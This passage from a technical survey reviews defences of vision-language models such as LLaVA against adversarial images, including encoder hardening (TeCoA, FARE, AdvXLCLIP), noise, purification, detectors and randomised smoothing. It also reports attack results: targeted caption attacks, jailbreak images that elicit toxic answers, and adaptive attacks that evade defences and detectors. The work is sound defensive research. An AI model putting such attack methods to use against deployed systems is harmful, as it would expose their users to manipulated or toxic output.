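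The model becomes harder to fool but loses information that was useful on unaltered pictures. This is one reason adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on those pictures, and it fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of predictive but fragile features.

The result also depends on the strength of the inner attack. The model defended with thermometer encoding was trained against its developers' own, fairly weak attack. Its reported accuracy of 80% fell to 30% under Athalye and colleagues' attack, well below what Mądry and colleagues had achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues add that training only on L∞ perturbations gives limited protection against perturbations under other norms.

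### Hardening the encoder: TeCoA and FARE

Many vision-language models share CLIP's image encoder, so hardening it once could protect all of them. Mao's group was the first to harden it, with a method called TeCoA. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of texts such as "A photo of a dog". TeCoA trains the encoder on ImageNet so that the correct label remains the closest match even after the worst perturbation.

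Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with this. The training uses only the names of ImageNet's classes, so it can distort how the encoder represents everything else. It also compares vectors by their angle alone, so their lengths can drift, and a model such as LLaVA uses the lengths too. FARE, their alternative, needs no labels or texts:

minimise over g: sum over images of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖g(X + δ) − g_CLIP(X)‖² ]

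The new encoder g has to give an altered picture nearly the same vectors that the original CLIP encoder gives the unaltered one. The perturbation budget includes zero, so unaltered pictures also keep roughly their old vectors. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. The hardening took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

The table gives the average score of LLaVA-1.5 over two captioning and two question-answering tests, with encoders hardened at 4/255:

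| Encoder | Unaltered images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE preserves more of the model's ordinary performance than TeCoA and is slightly more robust, but the model still loses 44% of its score under attack at 2/255 and 60% at 4/255. But the 10,000-step targeted attack that always worked on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP never succeeded with either encoder, even at 4/255.

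Defences reduce ordinary performance much more on some tasks than on others. With FARE, CLIP's average accuracy as a classifier on 13 image datasets other than ImageNet fell from 73.1% to 61.1%. Its accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes TeCoA as overfitting and proposes guiding the training with better texts.

### Encoders trained adversarially at a larger scale

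Malik and colleagues argue that FARE's main advantage also limits it, because an encoder that must stay close to CLIP's original vectors cannot become very robust. In work from June 2026, they instead trained LLaVA around encoders that another group had adversarially trained on a very large set of web images and captions.

They tested each model with two attacks on 500 COCO photographs. The single attack ran Auto-PGD for 100 steps at half precision against one human caption. The ensemble was the staged attack from Schlarmann and colleagues, which uses several captions and finishes at single precision. The table gives the CIDEr scores, with AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H as the encoders trained on web data:

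| Encoder | Unaltered images | Single attack, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 |

FARE seems to keep 45% of the model's score under the single attack, but it keeps only 16% under the ensemble. Both attacks had full access and the same budget, so full access alone does not make a test strong. The test was also harsh on FARE, which was trained with a budget of 4/255. AdvXLCLIP-H keeps 47% of its score even under the ensemble, and its captions of unaltered photographs are as good as ordinary CLIP's. AdvXLCLIP-L does nearly as well and is the same size as CLIP's encoder, so size is not the main reason for the improvement.

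Malik and colleagues conclude that training on images together with text is the critical factor, and that scale alone is not enough. Their evidence for the first claim is fairly good. AdvXLCLIP-H scored only 43.9 under the ensemble after its developers trained it further, still adversarially, to classify ImageNet pictures. Their evidence for the second is weak. The encoder they cite, which scored 11.3, was small and trained only on ImageNet, so it differed from the others in size, amount of data and kind of data.

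Adding a robust encoder next to a fragile one does not help much, because the attacker only has to alter the fragile encoder's output. Under the single attack at 8/255, LLaVA scored 75.6 with the robust encoder AdvXL-G alone, but 10.9 with AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP together.

Malik and colleagues tested targeted attacks using 10,000 steps, 25 photographs and three target sentences. Close to 100% of the attacks succeeded against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. FARE gave some protection at a perturbation limit of 4/255, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the attacks rarely worked and the captions remained good.

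These encoders handle fog and strong changes in contrast worse than ordinary CLIP does, a weakness that doesn't show up in caption scores on clear photographs. As simulated fog went from light to heavy, LLaVA's caption score fell by 14% with ordinary CLIP, 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84% with FARE. Under strong changes in contrast, the hardened models lost about 95% of their score, while ordinary CLIP lost 31%. A developer who expects bad weather more often than attacks might reasonably keep the ordinary encoder.

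### Training the whole model

Adversarial training can also use the sentence loss of the complete model. The developer uses PGD to search for the image perturbation that makes the correct answer least likely, then updates the projection and the language model. Malik and colleagues used three PGD steps at 4/255 and kept the vision encoder frozen.

With ordinary CLIP, this made the model worse. On unaltered images, its average caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its accuracy on questions from 54.5% to 36.5%. Both stayed close to zero under the ensemble. Malik and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's fragile visual features. Plausibly, the frozen encoder gave the language model vectors that described the wrong thing, and training then rewarded the model for relying less on the picture. The experiment did not test the effect of training the ordinary CLIP encoder as well.

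With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training helped only a little, so most of the robustness came from the encoder. Under the ensemble at 8/255, the average caption score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On unaltered images, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and question accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. Updating the encoder as well lowered the caption score under attack to 35.1, apparently because it undid some of the earlier hardening.

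Hardening against wrong captions also reduces toxic output. Malik and colleagues built jailbreak images with Qi and colleagues' method and counted toxic answers to about 1,200 prompts:

| Budget | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L | AdvXLCLIP-L, whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 217 | 196 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 272 | 252 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 271 | 261 |

FARE did well at the smallest budget but did worse than no defence at the largest. The order of the other models is consistent, but the models are probably less robust than measured. Ordinary CLIP produced fewer toxic answers at 64/255 than at 16/255, so the attack cannot have found the best images at the larger budget. Schlarmann and colleagues had a similar result in 2024 at 16/255, when LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 harmful requests with ordinary CLIP and 15 with FARE. They warned that their test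 might overestimate robustness.

### Adding noise to the image

Malik and colleagues brought LLaVA with ordinary CLIP back to about the level of the hardened models by adding random noise to the images. This defence needs no training and hardly affected scores on images that had not been attacked. Much of the benefit remained when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged the loss over many noisy copies.

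But they say the protection does not extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker, and they recommend noise only against attackers who do not know the processing. Random resizing gives a reason to take that limit seriously. Its developers also tested an attack over several random patterns, and the defence kept 32.8% accuracy, but accuracy fell when Athalye and colleagues averaged over the full range of patterns.

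If noise restores LLaVA's captions, the encoder's response must change sharply around the adversarial image, because noise could not undo the attack on the linear model. Even noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range would typically change that model's score by 0.15, while the attack changed it by 10.6.

Measurements of the encoder's output are consistent with this. As the noise increased, the vectors of adversarial images moved much further than those of ordinary images, and their cosine similarity to the vectors of the unaltered images rose from 0.53 to 0.71. In the hardened model, this similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise.

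Malik and colleagues infer that ordinary images lie in a broad region that CLIP learned during training, while adversarial images lie in a fragile region outside it. A region can be narrow in many directions and still be connected, so this does not necessarily imply the isolated pockets that Paiton and colleagues argued against. The inference may also apply only to the adversarial images that ordinary PGD finds. PGD's loss does not reward stability under noise, so a search that does reward it could find more stable adversarial images.

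### Cleaning and correcting images

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the model uses the image. Older methods rebuild the image with an image generator, which is slow. CLIPure, which *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) reviews, cleans the vector CLIP computes from the image instead of the pixels, and takes 1.14 times as long as ordinary CLIP.

In principle, an attacker can defeat even a perfect purifier. A purifier moves each image to the nearest realistic one, so it would not change an adversarial image that already counts as realistic. Athalye and colleagues found such images for Defense-GAN, a purifier for handwritten digits. Defense-GAN itself was imperfect and altered some of them, so their attack on the complete system succeeded only 45% of the time. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) includes an adaptive attack in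 its tests on captioning, question answering and classification. Such tests are more informative than those that use only ready-made adversarial images.

Another approach is a counterattack, in which the defender makes their own small changes to the image they receive. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports that an earlier counterattack gave limited robustness against 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255, and that a rival method of adjusting the text prompt for each image takes a lot of memory and computing. Its own version uses several views of the image to guide the counterattack.

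Changing every image can reduce accuracy on those an attacker hasn't altered, so newer methods first decide whether to intervene. *Beyond False Stability* and *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) both measure how far the image's vector drifts under noise, much as Malik and colleagues did. *ReACT-CLIP* reports competitive accuracy on unaltered images, and its largest gain over the best earlier defence is 46.5 points of accuracy. An attacker who knew the rule could add a term to the attack's loss that favours low drift. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which also proposes a defence of this type, acknowledges that existing ones remain vulnerable to attacks designed to defeat them.

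### Detecting altered inputs

A detector tries to reject adversarial inputs without changing the model. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares detectors that read the model's internal states or gradients with detectors that don't. Its altered images come from the methods of Qi and colleagues and of Wang, Ji and colleagues, neither of which tries to evade a detector. New detectors continue to appear, including one in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

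Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. A detector with a high AUROC can still flag many harmless inputs from ordinary users. Suppose one image in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of those but flags 1% of harmless images. Among 10,000 images, it raises about 100 false alarms and catches about one attack.

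A detector can also fail against attackers who know nothing about it. One of the nine ICLR papers proposed detecting adversarial images by their distances from neighbouring examples. Athalye and colleagues found that this detector missed images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

### Certified guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result, so a better attack cannot overturn it. The usual method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on each, and takes the most common result. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the most common result has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, no perturbation with an L₂ norm below

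R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same result, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993. With σ equal to a quarter of the brightness range, R is then about 0.62.

For a LLaVA-1.5 image, that guarantee covers a change of only about a quarter of a brightness step in every value. By the same calculation, covering a change of 8/255, whose L₂ norm is 18.3, would require noise more than seven times as strong as the full brightness range, which would destroy any picture. Stronger noise also lowers ordinary performance.

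Smoothing needs a fixed set of results to vote on, but a vision-language model writes free text. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by sorting the answers into categories, such as harmful and harmless, or into commands for a robot. The guarantee then depends on an upper bound on the sorting error rate. They also derive how the certified radius depends on the number of noisy copies, and find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough with little loss. This saves computation, because the model has to write a whole answer for each copy. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to mixed kinds of perturbation.

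Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Retention Score*, propose a cheaper measure for jailbreaks. They generate variations of an image, pair them with a set of prompts, and have a classifier judge how toxic the model's answers are. For each pair the score is

√(π/2) · max(P(non-toxic) − P(toxic), 0)

and the average over all pairs is the radius within which they say the output stays non-toxic. The method needs no gradients, so it also works on closed models, and it takes up to 30 times less computing than testing with attacks. But the proof assumes an unlimited number of generated images, and the score depends on the toxicity classifier. It is also an average, which can be larger than the safe distance for any one prompt, so it is more useful for ranking models than as a guarantee for a particular request.
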